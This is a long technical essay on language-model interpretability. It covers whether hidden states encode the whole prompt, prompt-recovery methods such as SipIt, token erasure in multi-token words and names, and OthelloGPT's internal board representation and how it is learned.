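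A larger search has the same weakness. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended each token in the vocabulary to them in turn. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. This is ten times the roughly 34 billion pairs of tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so the two prompts in each pair were apparently identical except for the added token. That token's embedding goes directly into the vector being measured, so the vectors could differ even if they held nothing about the earlier text.

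A smaller experiment addresses the question more directly. The researchers added the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The model predicts "dog" after every passage, but the vectors at "lazy" were all different. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two of these vectors was 0.046 in the first layer, 0.733 in the middle layer and 6.227 in the last.

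The vector at "lazy" must therefore contain some information about a passage that has no effect on the top prediction. That information doesn't have to be detailed, since about 13 bits are enough to tell 10,000 passages apart. Even an average of the passage's word embeddings would probably be enough to distinguish them. A stricter test would change a single word early in the passage and measure how much the vector at "lazy" changes.

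### How much text fits in one vector

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a vector can take only finitely many values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual vector has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits per entry it takes up 65,536 bits, which allows at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different vectors. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify an arbitrary one. Dividing gives

65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,860 tokens

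There are more sequences of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors, so at least two of these sequences must share a vector. The model accepts prompts of about 131,000 tokens, and encoding an arbitrary prompt of that length would take more than 30 times as many bits as the vector has.

Ordinary text is much more predictable than an arbitrary sequence, so it takes fewer bits per token to encode. If it took 3 bits per token on average, the limit would be about 22,000 tokens. Both figures are upper bounds, and the model may store far less.

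This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so even one of them can encode a text of any length, as the binary fraction did in the coin example. But the distances between vectors can become extremely small. If N vectors of d entries lie in a ball of radius R, the smallest distance δ between any two of them satisfies

δ ≤ 2R / (N^(1/d) − 1)

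because the balls of radius δ/2 around the vectors don't overlap and have to fit into a slightly larger ball. For all prompts of 131,072 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, N^(1/d) is about 128,000³², or roughly 10¹⁶³. Some pair of prompts must therefore be closer together than about 10⁻¹⁶³ times the width of the region. The theorem counts these two vectors as different, but 16-bit numbers can't represent the difference. The collision tests are very unlikely to come across such a pair, since 100,000 sampled prompts are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

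The weights also have finite precision. A computer can store only a finite set of possible weights, and a finite set has measure zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly exclude collisions in any model that people run. Nikolaou and colleagues tested models whose weights they had rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and the smallest distances increased. However, rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, which is not the same as rounding the activations.

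In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP activations n can't hold more information about the text than the residual vector m, even though n has 14,336 entries and m has only 4,096. This is because n is a function of m, so it has no more possible values than m does.

The limit applies to each layer separately. Attention can bring in new information at each layer, so the MLP activations from all 32 layers at a position could together hold up to 32 times as many bits. That would be enough to specify about 124,000 arbitrary tokens, still slightly fewer than the model accepts.

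In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this capacity a transformer can use. They kept a language model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find an input vector from which the model would reproduce a given text. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. A vector can thus hold several pages in a form that a transformer can read, which weakens the argument that a position must hold a limited summary because it has no room for more.

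However, the optimiser could adjust the vector many times for one particular text, and the vector had no other purpose. A model normally computes the vector at each position in a single pass, using weights that have to work for every text, and it needs the same vector to predict the next token. Cramming therefore shows how much a vector can hold, which may be more than a model normally stores there.

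### Recovery from the states at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt one token at a time. It requires the model's weights and the residual vectors from one layer at all positions. Suppose the prompt is "The dogs near the gate". The algorithm first runs the model on candidate tokens until one of them, "The", produces the vector observed at position 1. It then runs "The" followed by different candidates until "dogs" produces the vector observed at position 2, and moves on to position 3.

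Because attention is causal, the vector at each position depends on only one token that the algorithm hasn't yet recovered, so it searches the vocabulary only once per position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, it needs at most T × |V| tests. It also tolerates errors in the observed vectors, as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors.

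In practice, SipIt needs far fewer tests because it uses gradient descent to choose which tokens to try first. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a continuous vector, adjusts it to bring the model's output closer to the observed vector, and tries the tokens with the nearest embeddings. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token correctly and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

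Nikolaou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with 100-token prompts from the model's training data, from Wikipedia and from a random token generator. It recovered all of them exactly, and the random ones took the least time. The method therefore doesn't rely on guessing what a plausible text would say.

SipIt recovers the exact prompt, but this is not evidence that any one position holds the whole text. SipIt uses the vector at "gate" only to find the word "gate", since it has already worked out "The dogs near the" from earlier vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes at most 17 bits from each vector, enough to choose one token.

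The same procedure, run on the embeddings before any attention, would also recover every prompt exactly (provided that no two tokens share an embedding), even though no embedding contains information about the rest of the text. We would expect perfect recovery from all positions under any of the three accounts, including local storage.

A later study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), also used the hidden states at every position. It tested the last layer of GPT-2 Small on the first 10 tokens of web documents. Unlike SipIt, its method finishes adjusting the continuous embedding before testing any real tokens. It then tests the tokens nearest to that embedding and keeps the first that reproduces the observed vector.

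With up to 2,000 candidates per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. On a shared set of 100 prompts, this larger search recovered 96%, while SipIt recovered all of them and was about 47 times faster.

Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, while names and technical terms were almost always recovered correctly. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words lying close together in the embedding table, so that a small error in the optimised embedding leads to the wrong word. If they are right, the errors come from the search rather than from information missing in the hidden states.

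One measurement suggests that changing a word alters the vectors after it, at least within ten tokens. When the prompt was recovered correctly, the mismatch between computed and observed vectors stayed around 10⁻¹¹ throughout. After a wrong token, the mismatch rose at that position and kept rising at later ones, and by the end of the prompt the total was about ten orders of magnitude higher. Some of the later rise comes from further wrong tokens.

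### Recovery from the last position

Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. In principle, someone could run the model on every possible prompt and look for a match. For a 20-token prompt in Llama's vocabulary, this would take up to 10¹⁰² runs, whereas SipIt needs at most 2.6 million tests because it can check each token separately.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model, an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from a language model's next-token probabilities. The language model computes these probabilities from the last layer's vector at the last position, so that vector must contain any information about the prompt that the inverter gets from them. A trained neural network can therefore decode part of the prompt from a single position.

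It is harder to say how much of the prompt the probabilities determine. Nikolaou and colleagues note that such reconstructions are approximate and come with no guarantee. The inverter has also learned what prompts usually look like, so it may fill in words that the probabilities don't determine. The same concern applies to verbalisers, which are language models trained to put the content of one activation vector into words. A fair test would be to compare the inverter with one that guesses without the probabilities, or to run it on random tokens, where knowing what people usually write doesn't help.

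Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered more prompts exactly by using the probabilities at a sequence of output tokens. Each set of probabilities comes from a different position, where the model can attend to the prompt again, so the improvement may come from information that was still at earlier positions when the model produced its first output token.

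### A fingerprint that nobody can read

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of bits. For practical purposes this hash identifies the text, but no feature of the text can be decoded from it. Different texts can share a hash, but for a good hash function nobody can find two that do. Anyone with a hash and a list of candidate texts can therefore pick out the right one by hashing each candidate. But they can't tell from the hash alone whether the text is in French or has a plural subject, because changing one letter changes about half of the bits.

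The last-token vector might determine the prompt without making its features available to a probe or to the rest of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that last-token states "faithfully encode the full input" and that this is a sound basis for probing. They add that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. That is correct for exact real-valued vectors, but a researcher who trains a probe usually wants to know whether the feature is easy to read, which does not follow from injectivity.

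The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which has learned no features of language, and for vectors with only four entries, however long the prompts are. It is also compatible with the local-storage account. Attention never gives an earlier position a weight of exactly zero, so "dogs" will normally have some effect on the vector at "gate" even if the model only ever reads the plural from position 2. All three accounts predict injectivity, so confirming it doesn't help to choose between them.

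Trained transformers are nevertheless very different from hash functions. In the collision tests, the prompts with the closest hidden states were near-duplicates, whereas the hashes of near-duplicates are no more alike than those of unrelated texts. Gradient descent led SipIt to the right token after it had tried only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, and a hash would give it no such guidance. Nikolaou and colleagues also added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small and estimated that the resulting vectors vary in about 16 to 21 dimensions, whereas a good hash would spread them across all 768.

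This structure suggests that some features are readable, and the language neurons are a clear example. But most of the evidence for it comes from varying the last token or comparing prompts that are similar throughout. A word several hundred tokens back could still affect the vector in a way that no realistic reader could interpret. So the hash comparison is a good objection to inferring the whole-prefix account from the theorem, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

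### Does the proof extend to MLP activations?

Nikolaou and colleagues prove their theorem for the residual vector that leaves a layer. Their argument appears to extend to the MLP activations inside the layer, but they don't claim this, and what follows is an inference from their proof.

For a fixed prompt, the activations n are also a real-analytic function of the weights if the activation function is real-analytic. The paper's appendix also proves this for the gated MLPs of recent models. For any two prompts, the distance between their activations is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights of measure zero. The weights that the original proof uses to make the residual vectors differ rule out the first case, if W_in is chosen so that at least one neuron's activation also differs. The argument about gradient descent concerns only the weights, so it applies without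 change.

If this is right, different prefixes almost surely give different MLP activations in exact arithmetic, with two exceptions. First, in a ReLU model, two prompts could both set every neuron in a layer to zero. This is unlikely with thousands of neurons, but it could happen over a whole region of weights, so its probability is not zero. Second, in the first layer of the Pythia models, MLP activations depend only on the current token, so they are the same for any two prompts that end in the same token.

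## Names, truncated context and the forgetting of recent tokens

Deleting the beginning of a text will almost certainly change the vector at a later token, but the change may be very small. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured this change in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Neel Nanda and colleagues on how language models recall facts. The team compared residual vectors, not MLP activations, in Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model from the family in which Gurnee and colleagues found language neurons.

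### Deleting all but the last few tokens

The team ran the model on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then ran it again on only the last token, the last five or the last ten, and compared the two residual vectors at the final token, layer by layer. Their measure was the cosine similarity

cos(r_full − μ, r_short − μ)

where r_full and r_short are the vectors from the two runs and μ is the average residual vector over all tokens. The similarity is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Residual vectors often have a large component in common, so without subtracting μ even unrelated tokens could look alike. To interpret the result, the team suggests squaring it. If a vector consists of 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 means that the two runs share about 81 of them.

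With five tokens, the similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then roughly levelled off, apart from a rise in the last layer. Even in the early layers it was below 1, so those layers already carried some information from further back. With ten tokens, it was usually still not close to 1. Google DeepMind concluded that early layers specialise in nearby text, but only partly.

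The team guesses that the middle layers hold information about the wider text for use at later tokens, and that the model has cleared it away by the last layer because nearby words are often enough to predict the next token. This would fit with the absence of pre-caching in the last layer.

Immediately after the first layer, runs with five tokens gave a much higher similarity than runs with one, so nearby words affect the vector from the start. This counts against another explanation for the high similarity in early layers, which is that each layer adds only a little to the current token's embedding. If that were the reason, deleting the context wouldn't make much difference at first.

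It is less clear that early layers use nearby text and later layers use distant text. The curves for five and ten tokens fell roughly in parallel, which we would also expect if the model gradually took in text from every distance and nearby words mattered more. Windows of 50 or 100 tokens would be a better test, because five and ten tokens are both short distances.

The test also can't show which features a vector holds. Cosine similarity mostly reflects a vector's largest components, and a feature such as the language of the text may be a small one. And five French words are usually enough to identify a text as French, so the feature may be present in both runs.

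The same caution applies to the MLP activations. When deleting the context barely changes the residual vector entering a Pythia layer, most of the layer's neurons receive nearly the same input, but the activation of a neuron that responds to one small component of that vector could still change a lot.

The similarity also depended on the kind of token. After the first layer, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for alphabetic tokens other than common words, lower for common words such as "the" and lower still for punctuation. Google DeepMind suggests several reasons. Many alphabetic tokens are fragments of longer words, which the model has to put together before it can do much else. A comma has a clear meaning from the start, and earlier work had found that models use commas to summarise the sentiment of a clause. Full stops and newlines near the start of a text sometimes get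 unusually large vectors, so deleting the context may change how the model processes them. If the first two reasons are right, activations at a comma will carry more information about the wider text than activations in the middle of a word.

More recent work supports the same conclusion for early layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words into two tokens and found a direction in Llama-2-7B's residual stream that predicts whether the model will put each word back together. They fitted the direction on words with no surrounding text, where it ranked a successful case above a failed one 94% of the time. At layer 2, the same direction reached 91% on new words inside Wikipedia sentences, but in deeper layers it did much worse than a direction fitted on words in sentences. Busigin and Pinter attribute the decline to information from the surrounding text, which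 accumulates at the position with depth.

### How a name comes together at its last token

A name such as "Space Needle" consists of several tokens, and the model can't identify it as a tower in Seattle until the name is nearly complete, because "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The last token is therefore the first position where the model can reliably represent the whole name.

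In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to show that this position is important. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name in a factual prompt, which made the correct answer much less likely. They then restored one activation at a time from a run without noise and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

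Restoring the state at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and versions of the experiment that treated MLP and attention blocks separately suggested that the MLPs in the middle layers were responsible. Meng and colleagues argued that these MLPs store facts about the subject. The experiment restored the MLPs' outputs, which also tests their activations, because the activations affect the rest of the model only through those outputs. The model therefore uses information in the MLP activations at the end of a name. This does not by itself show that the MLPs store the facts, and the added noise puts the model in states that it never encounters in training.

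In another *Fact Finding* post, Google DeepMind examined the MLPs more closely. The team used the names of athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For names of two tokens, they reduced the relevant part of Pythia 2.8B to a few steps:

- Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy information about the first name to the surname's position, where it adds to information about the surname.
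- The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation of the sport, which a linear reader can decode.

With everything else removed, the five MLPs still gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set.

The difficult step is to recognise a combination. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this says nothing about a Michael Duncan. Suppose a neuron adds one score for the first name to another for the surname and fires if the total passes a threshold. Then

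score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If both real players pass the threshold, at least one of the invented names must pass it too.

The team tested two explanations of how the MLPs overcome this. One was that many neurons each detect a few combinations directly, with enough overlap for their errors to cancel out. If so, the MLPs should work independently, and the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. Neither prediction held. Cutting the connections between the MLPs made recall worse, and across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact poorly predicted its importance for another.

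The other explanation was "hash and lookup". The first MLPs would turn each name into a vector almost unrelated to that of any other name, even one that shares a first name or surname, and later MLPs would look up facts from this vector. In support of this, most of the MLPs broke much of the additive structure in the equation above. But with a pure hash, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup, and a linear probe improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with its clearest jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, which a pure hash would not produce. Google DeepMind rejected the strong form of the idea and kept a weaker one, which they admit is extremely hard to falsify.

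One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. Its activation was higher for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. This is direct evidence that an MLP activation carries a fact that depends on more than one token, and that the model uses it. But the neuron isn't a dependable sign of baseball in other text. On Wikipedia, it also fired on the "External" in "External Links".

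### Attention brings the pieces and the MLP combines them

Ordinary words often consist of several tokens too, and models combine those tokens in a similar way. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling the tokens of real ones. A simple classifier told the two apart with up to 89% accuracy from Llama-2-7B's residual vector at the word's last token. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, so the vector changes in a distinctive way once the word is complete.

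Busigin and Pinter patched attention and MLP outputs separately to determine what each block does. They took words that are normally a single token in Llama-2-7B and split them in two. To measure how well the model reconstructs a split word, they compared the layer 30 residual vector at the last piece with the one for the intact word. The model reconstructs some words well and others badly, with a similarity of 0.91 for "po|or" but only 0.48 for "err|or".

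These two words share their second piece, so at "or" the model can identify the word only through attention. Busigin and Pinter took attention outputs at the second piece from successful runs and put them into failed runs. The swap had the largest effect in layer 1, where it moved the result an average of 53% of the way to the successful word. For pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", swapping the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while swapping the MLP output in the same layer moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

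Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. Most of the processing took one to five layers in models that encode position as Llama does, and five to ten in models that use learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does. In longer words, the middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last.

They also compared split words with ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Swapping the attention output in layer 1 closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for ordinary pairs. So, at least in this layer, the previous token has much more influence when it is part of the same word. There would be no obvious reason for such a large difference if each position simply collected everything before it.

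The two groups disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. In 85% of the words they examined, an MLP output at the last token pointed to the whole word before the residual vector did. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by factors between 0 and 4, and reconstruction quality changed smoothly. They take this to rule out a discrete lookup. That inference seems too strong, because they scaled the output after the neurons had responded, so the effect could be smooth even if the MLP retrieved the word all at once.

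*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes the same process, called word recovery, in words fed to a model one character at a time. In one experiment, removing the recovered word's direction from the residual vectors at all its characters, starting in early layers, substantially reduced performance on tasks. The model therefore uses the assembled word, but the experiment doesn't show that the last position alone matters, because it removed the direction at every character at once.

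### The pieces become harder to read

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" does not show that the previous token was "Star", although we might expect it to if the vector represents the film.

They trained linear probes on the residual stream of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile. At each layer, separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They then tested the probes on the names in factual prompts that each model had answered correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b).

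At the last token of a name, the probes for the current and previous tokens lost accuracy sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues place this loss around layer 10 of 32 and call it erasure. The same loss occurred at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, such as "intermittent", in Wikipedia articles. It was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names. In ordinary text from the Pile, the probes lost accuracy gradually.

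Feucht and colleagues used the effect to define a score, which gives a rough measure of its size in individual cases. Let δ be the fall in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens, the score combines δ for the last token itself with δ for the tokens one and two places before each position in the sequence. It adds δ for tokens in the sequence, subtracts δ for tokens before the sequence, and divides the total by 2n + 1, the number of terms.

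"Intermittently", with four tokens in Llama-2-7b, scored 0.613. Six of its nine terms concern the word's own tokens. If the tokens before the word stayed as readable as they had been, the probability of the word's own tokens must have fallen by

0.613 × 9 / 6 ≈ 0.92

on average, which is nearly a complete loss for the probe. This is one of the highest scores and not a typical one. When Feucht and colleagues used the score to find words in Wikipedia articles, they recovered only 1.6% of those with several tokens, partly because they kept only sequences that occurred more than once. The loss is clear on average, but it doesn't reliably mark the end of each word.

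When a name was a single token, probes on its vector could still identify the preceding token nearly 100% of the time, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain why recent tokens are forgotten at longer names. The model seems to lose information about the individual tokens in a word or name once it has represented the whole. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and for most predictions the meaning of the whole word is more useful than knowing that the third token was "he".

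This result counts against the whole-prefix account if that account requires that a linear probe can recover every earlier token at every position, because at the end of a long word the probe may not recover even the previous token. Token erasure is still compatible with a position carrying the meaning of the whole text without its exact wording.

### Unreadable to a probe, but not necessarily gone

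The injectivity theorem implies that the erased tokens remain identifiable, and a better decoder than a linear probe might recover them. Feucht and colleagues trained each probe on all kinds of tokens. If the model stores "Star" along a different direction at the end of a name than in most other places, such a probe would miss it there. They checked that names were not unusually rare in the training data, but training a probe only on the ends of names would be a more direct test.

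Kaplan and colleagues used the language model itself to decode the residual vector at a word's last token. They inserted the vector into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" in place of X. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B produced all the word's original tokens 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 77.4% of words, it did so with a vector from at least one layer.

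This is good evidence that a single position can hold enough to reproduce several tokens. But the success rate peaked at layer 7 and then declined, whereas the probes lost the tokens around layer 10. The experiment therefore says less about the layers after the loss. (The decline might also mean only that a vector from a deep layer is in the wrong form to serve as input.)

The model may also infer the tokens from the word, much as a person who recognises a word can spell it. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the input embedding closest to the vector at the last piece was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. Someone who knows that the word is "cats" can spell it, but can't tell from the word alone whether the input was "ca|ts" or "c|ats".

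Some evidence suggests that information about a word's form survives separately from its meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed the residual vectors of Llama-2-7b with the weights of attention heads that copy literal tokens. They could then do arithmetic on the form of words, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". With the weights of heads that copy meanings, they could do arithmetic on relations such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing", and the nearest vector was the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. A feature can thus be much easier to read from one part of the vector than from another, and the model has attention heads that read different parts.

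The question is even less settled for MLP activations, because Feucht and colleagues probed only the residual stream. The same probes might do better or worse on the MLP activations at "astern".

If a word's last token loses information about the word's earlier pieces, this may do little harm, because the model can still read them at their original positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of copying heads by where they attend. Heads that copy literal text attend to the next token to be copied, while heads that copy meanings attend to the last token of a word. Disabling the first kind mainly damaged verbatim copying, and disabling the second mainly damaged tasks that depend on what words mean. To repeat "northeastern" exactly, the model can copy "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in turn from their own positions, so "astern" doesn't have to hold them all.

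## A board-game model that represents the whole board at each move

To test whether one token position summarises everything before it, it helps to know what a correct summary would contain. Nobody can write one down for ordinary text, but for a board game it is the arrangement of the pieces. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello and looked for the arrangement of the pieces in its residual stream.

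Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour may depend on moves from any stage of the game.

The model, OthelloGPT, has 8 layers and residual vectors with 512 entries. Each token names the square where a player has just placed a disc, and the model learns to predict the next token. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, with no board, rules or mention of colour. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that opened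 on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

### Reading the board at one token

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual vector at a single position, after each layer, to classify every square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the rate of about 27% for a model with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong after layer 7, while the same kind of probe got 26% wrong on the untrained model. A powerful probe might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves, but then we would expect it to do well on the untrained model too, since that model's vectors also depend on every move.

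Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong feature, the colour of each disc. They instead trained a linear probe on the residual stream to predict whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, and it reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 75% for colours. The current player is black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a linear probe can't make that switch. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature, even if the vector contains the information.

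In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.

Nanda and colleagues probed the first layer's residual vector after attention had added its output but before the MLP, which is the vector m that the neurons receive. A linear probe on m distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, up from 76.8% before attention. The first layer's attention heads copy the list of occupied squares to every position, so the MLP has that list as input. This probe doesn't show whether the MLP's neurons preserve the list.

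The model needs several more layers to compute who owns each disc. It can't do this by updating the board once per move, because a result from one position reaches the next position only a layer later, and 8 layers are too few for 60 updates. The model must therefore recompute much of the board at each position from the moves themselves.

### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited the residual vector at the last position until their probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then took the model's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked for boards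 that no legal game can produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a probe direction to the residual stream. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

These edits work well only if researchers repeat them in several layers. Li and colleagues had the best results when they edited the vector after layer 4 and after every later layer. In one of their examples, the model restored the original disc in the layer after the first edit. The earlier moves are still available to attention, so later layers can use them to undo the edit at the last position. The model therefore uses the board at the last position, but that isn't its only record of the game.

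Both groups edited the residual stream, so neither tested the neurons on their own.

### The board is less than the game

OthelloGPT is the best example so far of a single position with a complete summary of what came before. However, a complete board is not a complete record of the prefix, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. With four squares always occupied and 60 that may be black, white or empty, a board takes at most

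60 × log₂ 3 + 4 ≈ 99 bits

whereas it could take up to 272 bits to specify the order in which the players filled the 60 squares. Nothing in the rules makes that order relevant once the board is known. A probe for the order of early moves would therefore be a better test of the whole-prefix account than a probe for the board.

Nanda and colleagues did find one piece of history in the residual stream, the set of discs that the latest move flipped. But the model probably computes this as a step in working out the new board. Subtracting a flipped disc's direction changed the predicted moves, so the model uses this information.

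The board probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. From about the middle, the correct legal moves also sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model can use simpler rules when the board is nearly full, since most empty squares are then legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked in the second half of games, so the model was still using it.

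Li and colleagues also found signs of forgetting. Probes of moderate size read a square's state most accurately when it had stayed the same for some time, but not for too long.

Two studies by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, are more pessimistic about OthelloGPT. Rofin and colleagues summarize them as finding that its board model is fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same legal moves. The model tends to group boards by their legal next moves, and it is less reliable about discs that don't affect those moves.

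That leaves two facts to explain. Why does the model represent these discs at all, and why does it represent them less well?

### Three routes for the training signal

A feature can develop only if some part of the training signal favours it. Rofin and colleagues divide this signal into the three parts introduced earlier: direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing.

Let r be the residual vector at position i after some layer, and let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The total training signal is the sum of the gradients ∇L_j over all positions. Now compute the gradients again while treating r as a constant, and call these ∇′L_j. Whatever disappears from a gradient must have passed through r. This gives

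direct = ∇L_i − ∇′L_i

pre-cached = Σ (∇L_j − ∇′L_j), over positions j after i

shared = Σ ∇′L_j, over all positions j

Positions before i don't appear in the second line because r can't affect their predictions. When we add the three lines, every ∇′ term cancels, leaving only the total gradient, so there is no fourth route.

If r is the vector at "gate" in "The dogs near the gate bark", the direct part comes from the error in predicting "bark". The pre-cached part comes from errors at later positions that attend to "gate". The shared part comes from every path that avoids r, such as the prediction at "near".

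To find out which part built a feature, Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model and fitted linear probes to it. Each probe gave a direction w. They then repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of games. At each step t they considered the mismatch

R = ½ (w · r_t − w · r_final)²

which measures how far the feature was from its final value, and calculated how much each part of the update reduced it. The total over the whole run is that part's influence on the feature.

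They called a square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Empty squares did not count. The 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part were:

| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
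| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences are positive, so the model still learns to represent these squares. Their combined influence is clearly lower than for useful squares, which explains why the representation is weaker. Probes also read useful squares more accurately than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

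Most of the contribution for useless squares seems to come from circuit sharing. The midpoint of its interval is 6.4, compared with 1.8 for pre-caching. This gives some support to the whole-prefix account. But the table also shows a bias towards information needed for the next prediction, which fits the selective-summary account better.

The evidence is limited because Rofin and colleagues used a 6-layer model, smaller than Li and colleagues' model, and measured influence for only 16 central squares at every fourth move. They also trained the model only once, so the intervals don't reflect differences between training runs. "Useless" here means useless for the next move. A disc that doesn't matter now may well matter five moves later, so these squares aren't examples of information that is never useful to the model.

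### Training a model that cannot prepare for later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term pre-caching and contrasted it with a simpler explanation, breadcrumbs. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes at each position only the features it needs for the prediction there, and those features happen to be useful at later positions too.

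Wu and colleagues distinguished between the two using myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each prediction to the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there to improve later predictions. If an ordinary model relies on pre-caching, the myopic model should have a higher loss.

They first built a task where pre-caching should help. The model receives a random number x(n) at each position. With probability p, it must output

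sin(10 · x(n − 1)) + … + sin(10 · x(n − 10))

and otherwise it must output x(n). It is easiest to compute one sine at each position and add up ten of them later, although no position needs its own sine for its own output.

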